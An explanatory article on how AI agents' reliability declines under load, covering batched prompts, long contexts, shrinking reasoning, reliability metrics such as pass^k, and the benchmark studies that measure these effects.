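# How AI agents fail under load: concurrent tasks, long contexts, long runs and interruptions

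## What load means for an AI agent and how reliability is measured

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to complete a task over many steps. People use agents to write software, analyse data and handle customer requests. An agent that reliably completes a task when given only that task may fail when the task shares a prompt with others, comes late in a long run, competes with other pending work or is interrupted. These conditions are all forms of load, which means anything that adds to what an agent must handle at once or in one run.

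Suppose a developer asks an assistant to build a program from its source code and, before the slow build finishes, also asks it to clean up a file of sales figures and fix a bug. *AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents manage many jobs on one machine, uses a similar mix of jobs as its example.

The language model inside the assistant only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the commands the model writes, adds the results to what the model sees next, and repeats. The context is all the text the model can see when it produces its next output. Here it consists of the three requests, the commands so far and perhaps several thousand lines of build log. Developers measure context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each model has an upper limit called its context window. Current models usually write out their reasoning before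 they answer or pick a command, and the tokens in that text are called reasoning tokens. The assistant can also hand the sales file to a subagent, a separate model session with its own context, and get back only the result.

### Five kinds of load

The developer's requests can load the assistant in five ways:

- Items in one prompt: the sales job may ask for a category for each of 100 products in a single request.
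- Context length: the build log can be far longer than the requests themselves, and most of it has no bearing on the bug.
- Dependent steps: to fix the bug the assistant has to reproduce it, find the cause, edit the code and run the tests, and a wrong diagnosis spoils everything after it.
- Tasks pending at once: with three jobs open, the assistant has to decide what to start, what to leave running and what to come back to.
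- Interruptions: halfway through the sales file, the developer writes that last month's figures are wrong and sends a new file.

In ordinary use, these loads rise together. A hundred products take up more context than ten. Every step adds a command and its output to the context, so a long run usually means a long context. Pending tasks add their own logs and half-finished results to the same session, and each new request may interrupt work already under way. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller et al., 2026) describes this build-up of tool outputs and histories as the normal condition of agents in production. A developer who sees the bug fix go wrong at the end of such a morning cannot tell which load caused the failure, yet each load needs a different remedy. Trimming the log helps if the problem is length, but does little if the problem is a hundred products in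 one request.

An experiment therefore has to vary one kind of load and hold the others constant. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) did this for the number of items and the length of the input. They gave models up to 2,000 short items, such as film reviews, and asked for one combined answer, such as the number of positive reviews. They used only items that every model had handled correctly on their own. In another test, they added irrelevant sentences to each item, raising the average item length from about 136 to 326 tokens, and success at a given number of items barely changed. Success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and at −0.37 with total length, but the correlation with length nearly disappeared once they held the number of items fixed. The padding repeated the same few sentences, which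 may be easy for a model to ignore, and they did not test extremely long inputs. The result therefore doesn't rule out an effect of context length in general, but it does show that when performance falls in a "long context" test, the cause may be the number of items.

Studies of full agents rarely achieve such a clean separation. When Zhu and colleagues moved tasks from separate runs into a shared stream, the tasks also began sharing a file system, a task list, some extra instructions and one machine's memory. They state that their comparison measures the combined effect of all these changes.

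### Success in one run and success in every run

Most benchmarks report single-run success: the share of attempts, averaged over tasks, in which the agent completes the task. But the same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, because models usually pick their words partly at random. A stricter measure, pass^k, comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service. It is the probability that k repeated runs of the same task all succeed, averaged across tasks. (The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, which suits work where a test can pick out the good attempt.) To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the c successes, and compute

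pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. A task that passes in four runs out of five has a single-run success of 80%, a pass^2 of 6/10, or 60%, and a pass^5 of zero.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in reliability. Suppose one agent passes five of ten tasks every time and always fails the other five, while a second passes each task at random half the time. Both have a single-run success rate of 50%, but their pass^5, the chance of passing a task in all five runs, is 50% for the first and about 3% for the second. A user can give the first agent only the five tasks it passes, but has to check everything the second one does. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference as outcome consistency, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)²,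 where p is the share of runs that pass. It is 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, five times on each task and found that outcome consistency was low throughout and that overall reliability rose more slowly than accuracy.

Real agents fall at different points between the two extremes. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single runs and had a pass^20 of 47.5%. Kimi-K3 was nine points behind on single runs, at 57.4%, but 30 points behind on pass^20, at 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts and succeeded in 51.7% of single runs, but its pass^20 was 10.9%.

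These figures also show that failures are concentrated on particular tasks. If Claude Opus 5 had had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on about 0.03% of them, but it did so on nearly half. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those a model always, sometimes or never solves. On one class of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents had no task that they solved in all three attempts. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), only 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once in five runs passed every time, yet the average score barely changed between runs because the gains and losses cancelled out.

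To show that load caused a failure, an experimenter needs an accurate measure of how often the agent succeeds without load. Even three successes in three runs are weak evidence, because an agent with a true success rate of 80% on a task will pass all three about half the time. If an experimenter selects such a task because the agent passed all three runs, and then measures 80% under load, the apparent drop comes from the selection and load has had no effect. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues selected their tasks by this three-out-of-three rule, but guarded against the problem by measuring unloaded accuracy again in fresh runs.

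### The independence baseline and excess loss

Pass^k measures success on one task repeated in separate runs, whereas an agent under load usually has to get many items or steps right in the same run. The natural comparison is the independence baseline, which is the success rate expected if each item failed independently at its unloaded rate. For n items, each with an unloaded success rate of p, the baseline is p^n.

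The baseline falls quickly as the number of items grows, even for a very good agent. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of the 100 products in the sales file right, its chance of getting all 100 right is 0.99^100, or 37%. This figure assumes that load hasn't made the agent any worse at each product. If handling 100 products together lowers the success rate on each to 97%, the chance of getting all 100 right drops to 0.97^100, or about 5%.

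| | Success per product | All 100 right |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate as on a single product | 99% | 37% |
| Rate lowered by load | 97% | 5% |

The excess loss is the part of the fall that the baseline does not explain, here the 32 points between 37% and 5%. The fall from 99% for one product to 37% for a hundred is due to accumulation alone. Only a lower error rate or a check that catches errors can reduce the loss from accumulation. Splitting the file into ten batches does not reduce it, because ten batches with a success rate of 0.99^10 each still give 37% overall. Splitting can recover the excess loss if smaller batches bring the success rate per product back towards 99%.

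A steep curve is therefore no proof that load impairs an agent. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a synthesis of 27 papers, conclude that failures compound nonlinearly with task length. A constant error rate would produce a nonlinear curve as well. Chen and colleagues' film reviews raise the same difficulty, because one misread review is enough to spoil the total. (For steps in sequence, a constant error rate means a constant hazard, the chance of failing in the next stretch given no failure so far, and forecasts built on time horizons, the length of task an agent can do at a stated success rate, depend on whether it really is constant.)

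Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested the baseline directly. They asked models for a piece of writing with one to ten simple instructions attached, such as a required keyword or a ban on commas, and kept the writing task the same throughout. To predict how often a model would satisfy all ten, they first multiplied the success rates for each instruction given alone. That prediction was off by 34 percentage points on average. When they instead used each instruction's success rate with the other nine present, the error fell to 2 points. Multiplication therefore works well enough if the rates are measured with all the instructions present, because an instruction's success rate can change when others are added. In a companion test on code, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed an instruction about line length 99% of the time when it was given alone, but 20% of the time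 when it was given with five others. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate fell from 97% to 2%. These models date from 2024, so the size of the effect should not be assumed to hold for current ones, but the same method can be used to test them.

Pooling results from different models and constraints can produce a misleading baseline. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and 12 constraints on a short text. Failures on different constraints were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.07, which supports the independence assumption. Across all models, the success rate was 70.7% for a single constraint. With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight only 5.7% of the time. Raising the pooled 70.7% to the eighth power gives 6.2%, which might suggest almost no excess loss, although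 the rate per constraint had fallen by 30 points. The two figures are close only by coincidence, because the models ranged from very weak to strong, and a few strong ones can account for most of the cases where all eight constraints were met. A sound baseline multiplies each model's own rates on the individual items and averages only afterwards.

### Three sources of failure

Excess loss measures the size of the damage but doesn't identify the cause. If the assistant returns the sales file with gaps, it may have misjudged some products or never gone back to them after the build finished, or the machine may have run out of memory halfway through.

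Worse reasoning means that the agent works on an item and gets it wrong, when it would have got it right if given that item alone. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues isolated this source of failure by putting several independent questions into one prompt, with no tools or scheduling. Claude Opus 5 scored about 7 points lower when ten graduate-level science questions shared a prompt, even though it had previously answered each one correctly three times out of three. The open-weight models, whose reasoning the team could measure in detail, used fewer reasoning tokens per question as questions were added. Lack of room cannot explain this drop, because most responses used less than a quarter of the context window.

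An agent that manages its work poorly can still have the skill to do each task, but it starts tasks too late, sticks to one while others wait, or loses track of something it has begun. Shortages of machine resources or time come from the agent's surroundings, such as too little memory, a busy processor or a deadline. An experimenter can study these shortages by controlling the scheduling instead of leaving it to the agent, as *AgBench* (2026) does. The benchmark sets how many tasks may run at once and gives each its own isolated environment, but all of them share the same processor, memory and storage.

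Zhu and colleagues tried to divide up a measured loss along these lines. They gave five agent systems 20 tasks over an hour, with a four-hour limit, and compared the results with the same tasks run separately. Success fell by 13 to 23 points. Tasks completed normally accounted for at most 1.3 points of the loss, so worse reasoning on finished work played a small part. For Claude Opus 5, 7.3 of the 13 points lost came from tasks that it never took on, had not finished at the limit, or completed only after the run had exceeded its memory allowance. For the other four systems, such tasks accounted for most or all of the loss. Among those tasks, management and scarcity are harder to tell apart. A task may be unfinished because the agent started slowly or because the deadline was short, and an agent that takes on too much at once creates its own memory shortage. When the team varied how GLM-5.3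 scheduled its work, the typical run used less than 30% of the available processing power while tasks waited, which points to management more than to a busy machine. The memory losses should be interpreted cautiously because the containers did not enforce the limit, and a benchmark rule scored the tasks zero whether or not the work was sound.

The proportions also change with the load. With ten tasks instead of 20, GPT-5.6-sol lost 14.5 points, about half of them on tasks it had completed.

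## Many tasks or items in one prompt

Putting several tasks into one prompt lets researchers study worse reasoning in isolation. People also do it to save money. If the developer's assistant sends each of the 100 products to the model separately, the developer pays for the same instructions 100 times. Sending many items together, called batch prompting, avoids this repetition.

Early tests suggested that batching did little harm. *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once* (Wang, Kodner and Rambow, 2025) introduced ZeMPE, a set of 53,100 prompts that combine problems from 18 existing benchmarks. Seven models, including GPT-4, classified short texts correctly 75.5% of the time with one text per prompt and 72.3% of the time in batches of 3 to 100. They also did about as well on batches of reasoning problems from a single benchmark as on separate problems. When a prompt mixed problems from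 different benchmarks, accuracy was lower than the single-problem scores predicted in 82% of comparisons, by an average of 13.5 points. These scores are averages per problem, which do not fall merely because a prompt contains more problems, so the shortfall is excess loss, meaning that the models became less accurate on individual problems.

The drop became much larger once researchers tested reasoning models on hard problems. Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *REST*, gave 34 models groups of maths, science and coding problems, and rotated the order so that each problem appeared in every position. DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.2% on grade-school maths whether the problems came alone or in groups. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, its accuracy fell from 81.7% alone to 52.5% in groups of two to five. Grouping also separated models that looked equal. Two smaller models trained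 on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 93.0% and 94.6% on a standard maths benchmark, but 66.8% and 89.0% when the same problems came in groups. (Instructions attached to a single task have limits as well: the strongest model tested by Vasileva satisfied all its constraints less than half the time once there were seven.)

### How reasoning shrinks as tasks are added

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues investigated why accuracy falls most on hard problems. They tested seven open-weight models and Claude Opus 5 on eight sets of questions, ranging from one-word facts to AIME problems. They selected tasks using the three-out-of-three method described earlier, then joined tasks from the same set in groups of 3, 6, 10 or 20 without changing their content. Accuracy fell on six of the eight sets. The two exceptions, one-word facts and yes-or-no common-sense questions, need little reasoning.

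To find out how much reasoning each task received, they gave every task a label, such as Q01, and told the model to write the label whenever it turned to that task. They could then count the tokens between labels. Nothing marks the end of the last task, so they added an ungraded dummy question to the end of each group. For each task they computed the ratio

r(k) = T(k) / T(1),

where T(k) is the number of reasoning tokens the task receives in a group of k, and T(1) is the number it receives alone. The ratio approximately follows a power law,

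r(k) ≈ k^m,

with a median m of −0.54 across models and question sets. The table shows what this exponent implies.

| Tasks in the prompt | Reasoning per task, compared with alone | Total reasoning, compared with one task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 3 | 55% | 1.7 times |
| 6 | 38% | 2.3 times |
| 10 | 29% | 2.9 times |
| 20 | 20% | 4.0 times |

If a model's total reasoning were fixed, m would be −1 and each of ten tasks would get a tenth of its usual reasoning. If each task got as much reasoning as it would alone, m would be 0. The median is about −0.5. Li and colleagues call this an implicit thinking budget because nothing in the prompt limits the reasoning.

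The exponent differs a lot between models. The three Qwen3 models had medians between −0.46 and −0.56, while the newer Qwen3.8 27B had a median of −0.15, so it kept about 71% of its reasoning per task in groups of ten. One model is too few to establish a trend, but it shows that severe shrinkage isn't inevitable.

Even a trivial second question can shorten a model's reasoning on the first. *ConPress* (Deng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) added a second question to maths problems and measured the reasoning that two small models spent on the first. Adding "1+1=?" cut it by 43% in one model and 49% in the other, about as much as adding a hard question did. A plain statement in place of the second question cut reasoning by only 15% and 9%, and an instruction to be concise cut it by only about a quarter. If the models were estimating the total work and dividing their effort accordingly, a trivial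 sum should have barely affected their reasoning on the first problem. Deng and colleagues think that several questions shift the model towards a terser style, without any planning. Li and colleagues leave the cause open, and note that reasoning also shortens when a prompt contains irrelevant text.

The power law probably understates the effect of adding a second question. With m at −0.54, it predicts a cut of 31% for two questions and 67% for eight. Deng and colleagues measured cuts of 48% and 51% for two questions, and 67% and 63% for eight. Li and colleagues tested no fewer than three tasks at a time, so they could not have seen this large initial cut. The two teams' results also differ for a 7B version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Deng and colleagues found strong shrinkage on maths problems, whereas Li and colleagues found almost none on a similar set, so the exact figures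 may depend on how a team attributes tokens to tasks.

### Why tasks that need long reasoning fail first

When tasks share a prompt, long and short ones lose about the same share of their reasoning, yet the long ones lose far more accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute this to the long tasks having less reasoning to spare. Suppose a model uses 2,000 tokens on an easy task that needs only 400, and 8,000 tokens on a hard task that needs 5,000. In a group of ten, both drop to 29% of their original length, or 580 tokens for the easy task and 2,320 for the hard one. That is still enough for the easy task but less than half of what the hard one needs. Li and colleagues call tasks that fail this way fragile.

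To check whether shorter reasoning alone can do this damage, they gave models a single task and cut off the reasoning at the length it had reached when the task was in a group. Accuracy fell in the same pattern, with the long tasks worst affected. It fell further than it had in groups, probably because a model that writes briefly can still reach a conclusion, while a sudden cut stops it halfway. Losing reasoning is therefore enough to cause failures of this kind, though other causes, such as confusion between tasks, may also contribute to the loss in groups.

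The training experiment in *ConPress* also suggests that models can cut more of their reasoning on easier problems without losing accuracy. Deng and colleagues collected correct solutions that models had written when given three problems at once, then trained the same models to write equally short solutions when given one problem. Qwen3-4B-Thinking then used 60% fewer tokens on a standard maths benchmark with no loss of accuracy. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, it used a third fewer tokens and lost 2.4 points.

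How much accuracy a model loses when its reasoning shrinks depends partly on its training. Li and colleagues compared three training stages of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and found that reasoning shrank at similar rates in all three. The model from the final stage, which used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, lost substantially less accuracy for the same reduction.

For a given model, the same tasks tend to lose the most accuracy at different group sizes. After a correction for measurement noise, the accuracy losses of individual tasks correlated at 0.81 between group sizes in the same model, but only at 0.24 between models. A developer who learns which tasks lose the most accuracy with one model therefore can't assume that the same will be true of its replacement.

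Results for Claude Opus 5 show how much the measured loss depends on the choice of tasks. The model lost about 7 points, as mentioned earlier, when it answered questions in groups of ten from the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, all of which it had reliably solved alone. On the full set, in groups of six, its score fell from 89.5% to 88.7%, a loss of 0.9 points before rounding. The smaller groups explain some of the gap, but the selection of questions also matters. A model can hardly improve on questions it nearly always gets right, while the full set includes questions that it often misses alone and may happen to get right in a group, which offsets some of the losses. The 0.9-point loss could also be chance, since it rests on five runs of 196 questions.

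The full set is the better guide to how batching affects average accuracy on a mix of tasks. The 7-point figure is more relevant to whether an agent that does a task reliably on its own will still do so when the task is batched with others.

### Grouping tasks by fragility

If easy tasks have reasoning to spare and fragile ones do not, they should go into groups of different sizes. Li and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure they call fragility-aware batching:

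1. Run every task several times alone and in groups of 3, 6, 10 and 20, and record how much accuracy it loses at each size.
2. Assign each task the group size with the best balance between tokens saved and accuracy lost, and set the exchange rate between the two so that the expected average loss stays within half a point.
3. Fill the groups, starting with the smallest, and never put a task in a larger group than its assigned size.

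Fragile tasks run alone or in small groups, while robust ones share a prompt with up to 19 others. The table gives the results on GPQA-Diamond. The last column shows results with a predictor that estimates a task's fragility from its text, for use on tasks that haven't yet been measured in groups.

| | Alone | Random groups of six | Groups by measured fragility | Groups by predicted fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
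| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5%, 689 tokens | −0.9 points, 18% fewer tokens | −0.4 points, 24% fewer | −2.0 points, 0.5% fewer |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.2%, 4,303 tokens | −4.0 points, 36% fewer tokens | +0.8 points, 5% fewer | +2.1 points, 0.5% more |
| Average of eight models | 64.7%, 5,802 tokens | −10.5 points, 61% fewer tokens | +0.2 points, 33% fewer | −0.5 points, 9% fewer |

Grouping tasks by measured fragility saved an average of 43% of tokens across seven of the eight question sets, and accuracy was 0.6 points higher than when tasks were run alone. The average excludes AIME, where almost every problem was already fragile in groups of three, so the procedure ran nearly all of them individually. Savings were 68% to 74% on the two easy sets, which contained one-word facts and yes-or-no questions, and roughly 32% on the other five. Batching also raised most models' accuracy on the two easy sets,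 by up to 6.7 points, perhaps because models overthink simple questions when they get them one at a time.

For the open-weight models, the measurements required running each task ten times alone and ten times at each group size, and each task needed a known correct answer. That effort makes sense for a fixed set of tasks that a company runs repeatedly, but most tasks people give an agent are new. The predictor is meant for new tasks. It saved 31% of tokens on average and lost at most half a point on any question set, but most of the saving came from easier questions. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved Claude Opus 5 almost no tokens and lowered its score by two points, so the case for this kind of batching is still weak for hard, unfamiliar work on a frontier model.

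A developer can apply the underlying finding without a predictor, because fragile tasks tend to be the ones that a model reasons about at length even when given them alone, and token counts are easy to log. The assistant could put many products from the sales file in one prompt and diagnose the bug in a separate session. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that agents hand steps with heavy reasoning to subagents with a fresh context, but they did not test this.

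Two more papers find that the best batch size depends on the task. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) increased the batch from 1 to 64 items for three Qwen3 models. Average accuracy held roughly steady below 16 items for sorting news by topic and below 8 for grade-school maths. It then fell sharply, most of all in the smallest model. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), where models compare their answers across a batch, spam detection was most accurate with 16 messages at a time and GPQA with two to four questions. With eight or more questions, GPQA responses were about 30% shorter than with four.

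Grouping related items can also improve accuracy. *SCBO* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.7-Max to predict answers to social surveys, and put questions with similar meanings in the same batch. Predictions were more accurate in batches than one question at a time, at every batch size tested. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy rose until batches reached about 8 to 16 questions, then levelled off or dipped slightly.

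### What happens under a fixed token limit

The models in Li and colleagues' experiments had room to write more. A harness often limits output, and the failures are then different. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models maths exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with a point value beside each question and a single budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. The models were told the budget and could skip questions or answer them in any order. A good strategy would be to start with questions that need few tokens and are worth many points.

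The models mostly worked through the questions in order until they ran out of tokens. In exams of 20 questions, DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on an average of 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro on 5.9. Fan and colleagues counted work as substantial if a question received at least 200 tokens or the model came back to it. Across all seven models in these 20-question exams, the number of tokens a question received had a correlation of −0.48 with its position and only 0.11 with its point value. In the ten-question exams, about a third of the reasoning went to questions that the same model got wrong even when it had ample tokens for that question alone.

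Working from top to bottom did little harm when the easiest questions were worth the most and came first, because it was then close to the best strategy. When the hardest questions came first, the scores of the two DeepSeek models fell by 16 to 19 points. With instructions to plan the budget, the five smaller models reached 54% of the 20 questions instead of 40%, but they still did not favour the valuable ones.

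A task's position matters much less when the model doesn't run into a limit. Li and colleagues found that, in groups of 20 maths problems, most models spent somewhat fewer tokens on later tasks and lost more accuracy on them, but Qwen3.8 27B did not. Under a tight limit, the model never attempts the later tasks, rather than losing a modest amount of accuracy on every task. A user who can't raise the limit can put the most important tasks first, so that the model is more likely to attempt them.

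### Thousands of easy items

Counting the positive reviews in a file may involve far more than 20 items, each trivial on its own. Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on eight tasks of this kind. Some tasks needed only mechanical checks, such as counting odd numbers or occurrences of the word "women". Others needed a little judgement, such as deciding whether "apple" meant the company or the fruit. A model succeeded only if its total was exactly right.

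For seven of the eight tasks, the average success rate stayed above 60% with fewer than 50 items. All the models' success rates dropped noticeably beyond 200 items. None exceeded 40% at 1,000 items, and all were below 20% at 2,000. GPT-5 had the highest average across all tasks and sizes, at 81.8%, while the weakest models averaged about 38%.

Chen and colleagues used the padding test described earlier to separate the effect of the number of items from that of context length. They also built extra prompts from the longest and the shortest items in each dataset. At each number of items, the correlation between length and success was between −0.05 and 0.12, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The position of the padding within an item also made no difference. This is good evidence that the number of items matters more than length in the middle of the range of item counts. The evidence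 is weaker at the ends of the range because most runs succeed with two items and most fail with 1,000, so length can have little effect on the success rate.

The accuracy of the totals doesn't show whether a longer list makes a model worse at each item. If a model got 99.9% of items right regardless of the list's length, and any error made the total wrong, its totals would still be wrong more often on longer lists.

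| Items | Chance of an exact total at 99.9% per item |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 500 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 13.5% |

These figures include no effect of load, yet they come close to the collapse that Chen and colleagues observed. The real baseline would be somewhat higher, because a false positive and a false negative can cancel out in a count. The study's selection of items does not rule out an error rate of one in a thousand, because one correct answer per item is little evidence about so small a rate. Only nine of the 16 models took this single-item test, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the seven that did not.

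A second version of the experiment, in which 12 of the models also had to label every item, provides better evidence. If errors were independent and occurred once per thousand items, a run of 2,000 items would contain two on average. Grok 4 Fast mislabelled at least one item in only 22% of its runs, but those runs contained an average of 117 wrong labels. Even if all of them had 2,000 items, that would be an error rate of about 6%. At a constant rate of 6%, almost every run of 100 items or more would contain an error. Nearly half of all runs were that long, so well over 22% would have been affected. The errors must therefore cluster in certain runs, where the model gets a large part of the list wrong, as it would if it lost its place or began to guess. DeepSeek R1 shows the same pattern, with about 50 wrong labels per affected run. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged between five and six, which is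 closer to scattered errors.

Long lists can thus cause excess loss, at least in some models, although the sharp drop in how often models get the total exactly right exaggerates it. Many failures also came from steps other than judging the items. Models sometimes labelled every item correctly but got the total wrong. At 2,000 items, nearly 30% of runs failed because the output was in a format the researchers' software couldn't read.

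The limit on output may have caused some of these failures. Chen and colleagues capped output at 20,000 tokens, or ten tokens per item for 2,000 items. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason why such a cap matters. They use a simplified mathematical model of a language model, in which each new token can draw on only a fixed amount of information about the earlier text. They prove that, for this model, the number of reasoning tokens needed to decide whether a list contains more ones than zeros grows at least in proportion to the list's length. Counting the ones and zeros exactly is at least as hard, because the count also shows which is in the majority. In their experiments, GPT-5.2's reasoning grew roughly in line with the length of the input, and performance dropped substantially when the token budget was too small.

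The proof concerns the rate of growth, so it does not show that ten tokens per item are too few. But if a model needs a constant number of tokens for each item, any fixed cap will make it fail once the list is long enough, even if its judgement of each item never gets worse. Chen and colleagues did not vary the cap, so it is unknown how many of the failures the cap caused.

The models also had no tools. An agent with a command line could count odd numbers with a one-line program. It could label film reviews 20 at a time, save the labels to a file and count them with a program. This would avoid arithmetic errors and keep each response short. Chen and colleagues did not test such methods, so their results at 2,000 items apply to models that must answer in a single response.

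Models rarely propose a better method themselves. The model left items out in 171 of 4,620 runs, and it suggested working in batches in only 27 of those. The harness has to split the items into batches, and it can also check that 100 products went in and 100 categories came out. That check catches missing products but not wrong categories.

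## Long contexts and forgotten instructions

An agent with only one task can still fail because its context is long. Suppose the developer's assistant has been working all morning. Its context now holds the logs of two builds, an old and a corrected sales file, and an early instruction to ask before deleting anything. When the assistant turns to the bug, it may miss the one log line that names the faulty function. It may use a nearly identical line from the first build instead, a mistake that researchers call interference. Or it may find the right line but reason about it less than it would in a fresh session. The assistant may also lose the instruction about deleting, because the harness replaces old context with a summary when the window fills up.

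Chen and colleagues found that the number of items in a prompt affected performance more than the prompt's length did, but their items needed very little reasoning. On harder problems, length alone can considerably reduce performance.

### Finding the right text

Before 2025, researchers mostly blamed long-context failures on retrieval, meaning the model could not find the relevant part of the input. The best-known evidence came from Liu and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that models made less use of information in the middle of a long input than of information near the start or end, an effect they named "lost in the middle". In other early tests, researchers hid one out-of-place sentence in a long text and asked the model to retrieve it. Such a sentence is fairly easy to find because it doesn't resemble the text around it.

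Newer tests add lookalikes. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes one such test, MRCR, in which a long conversation contains several similar pieces of writing and the model has to reproduce a particular one, such as the second poem about tapirs. The eight-needle version contains eight lookalikes. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on this version with a million tokens of context. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, and GPT-6 Astra (since succeeded by GPT-6.2 Astra) scored 96.3%. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra made no errors. The best models have nearly solved the problem of finding the right passage among lookalikes.

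Models score lower when they have to use the information they find. GraphWalks fills the prompt with the connections of a large network and asks the model to trace paths through it. According to Agentpedia's account of Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on the path-tracing task at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. Longer prompts hold larger networks, so some of the drop may come from the extra work of tracing paths through them. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests reasoning over long, fragmented medical records, and the top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, passes 43.9% of the time. The benchmark has no short version of the same cases, so there is no way to tell how much of the difficulty is due to length.

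### Failing with the right text in hand

To measure the effect of length alone, an experimenter has to keep the problem the same and check that the model can still find it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts for a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on the problems was 24.2% lower than without the essays.

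The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell, even when they moved the facts next to the question and put the spaces in front of both. Finally, they blocked the model from attending to the padding. The model then processed the same words as in the short version, but with the question 30,000 positions after the facts. On a task that only required adding three of 50 listed numbers, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47%. Du and colleagues connect this to earlier work that suggests training gives models too little practice with words that are far apart.

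The larger commercial models of the time did much better. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o still added the numbers perfectly and lost 7 points on grade-school maths, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the same problems. Distance alone may therefore hurt mainly small or older models.

As a remedy, Du and colleagues also had the model copy out the relevant facts, then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only those facts. On maths problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method helps only if the model copies the right facts, and an agent in the middle of a debugging session may not yet be able to identify them.

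### Shorter reasoning in irrelevant text

Irrelevant context also shortens the reasoning that newer models write before they answer. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five models on 400 olympiad-level maths problems, presenting each problem alone, after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays, and as the second question in a conversation, after an unrelated one. The table shows each model's accuracy on the problems alone, and how its accuracy and average number of reasoning tokens changed in the other two conditions.

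| | Accuracy alone | After Shakespeare | After an unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | −6.7 points, 43% fewer tokens | −7.5 points, 40% fewer tokens |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | −5.7 points, 32% fewer tokens | −1.7 points, 19% fewer tokens |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | −9.8 points, 51% fewer tokens | −4.5 points, 18% fewer tokens |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | −2.5 points, 14% fewer tokens | −0.3 points, 6% fewer tokens |
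| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | −4.0 points, 21% fewer tokens | −2.0 points, 3% more tokens |

Every model reasoned less and scored lower after the Shakespeare extract, although Gemini's loss of 2.5 points is small enough to be chance. The extract didn't seem to confuse the models. If they mentioned it at all in their reasoning, they called it irrelevant and returned to the problem. On an easier maths benchmark, a few hundred irrelevant tokens cut Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer insertions cut it by about half.

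Shorter reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, an unrelated earlier question shortened Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning by 74% but lowered its score by only 0.9 points. After the Shakespeare extract, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning on the same questions shrank by two-thirds and its score fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. When Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each, the losses were mainly on the medium and hard ones. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern when tasks shared a prompt, which is one reason to suspect a common cause.

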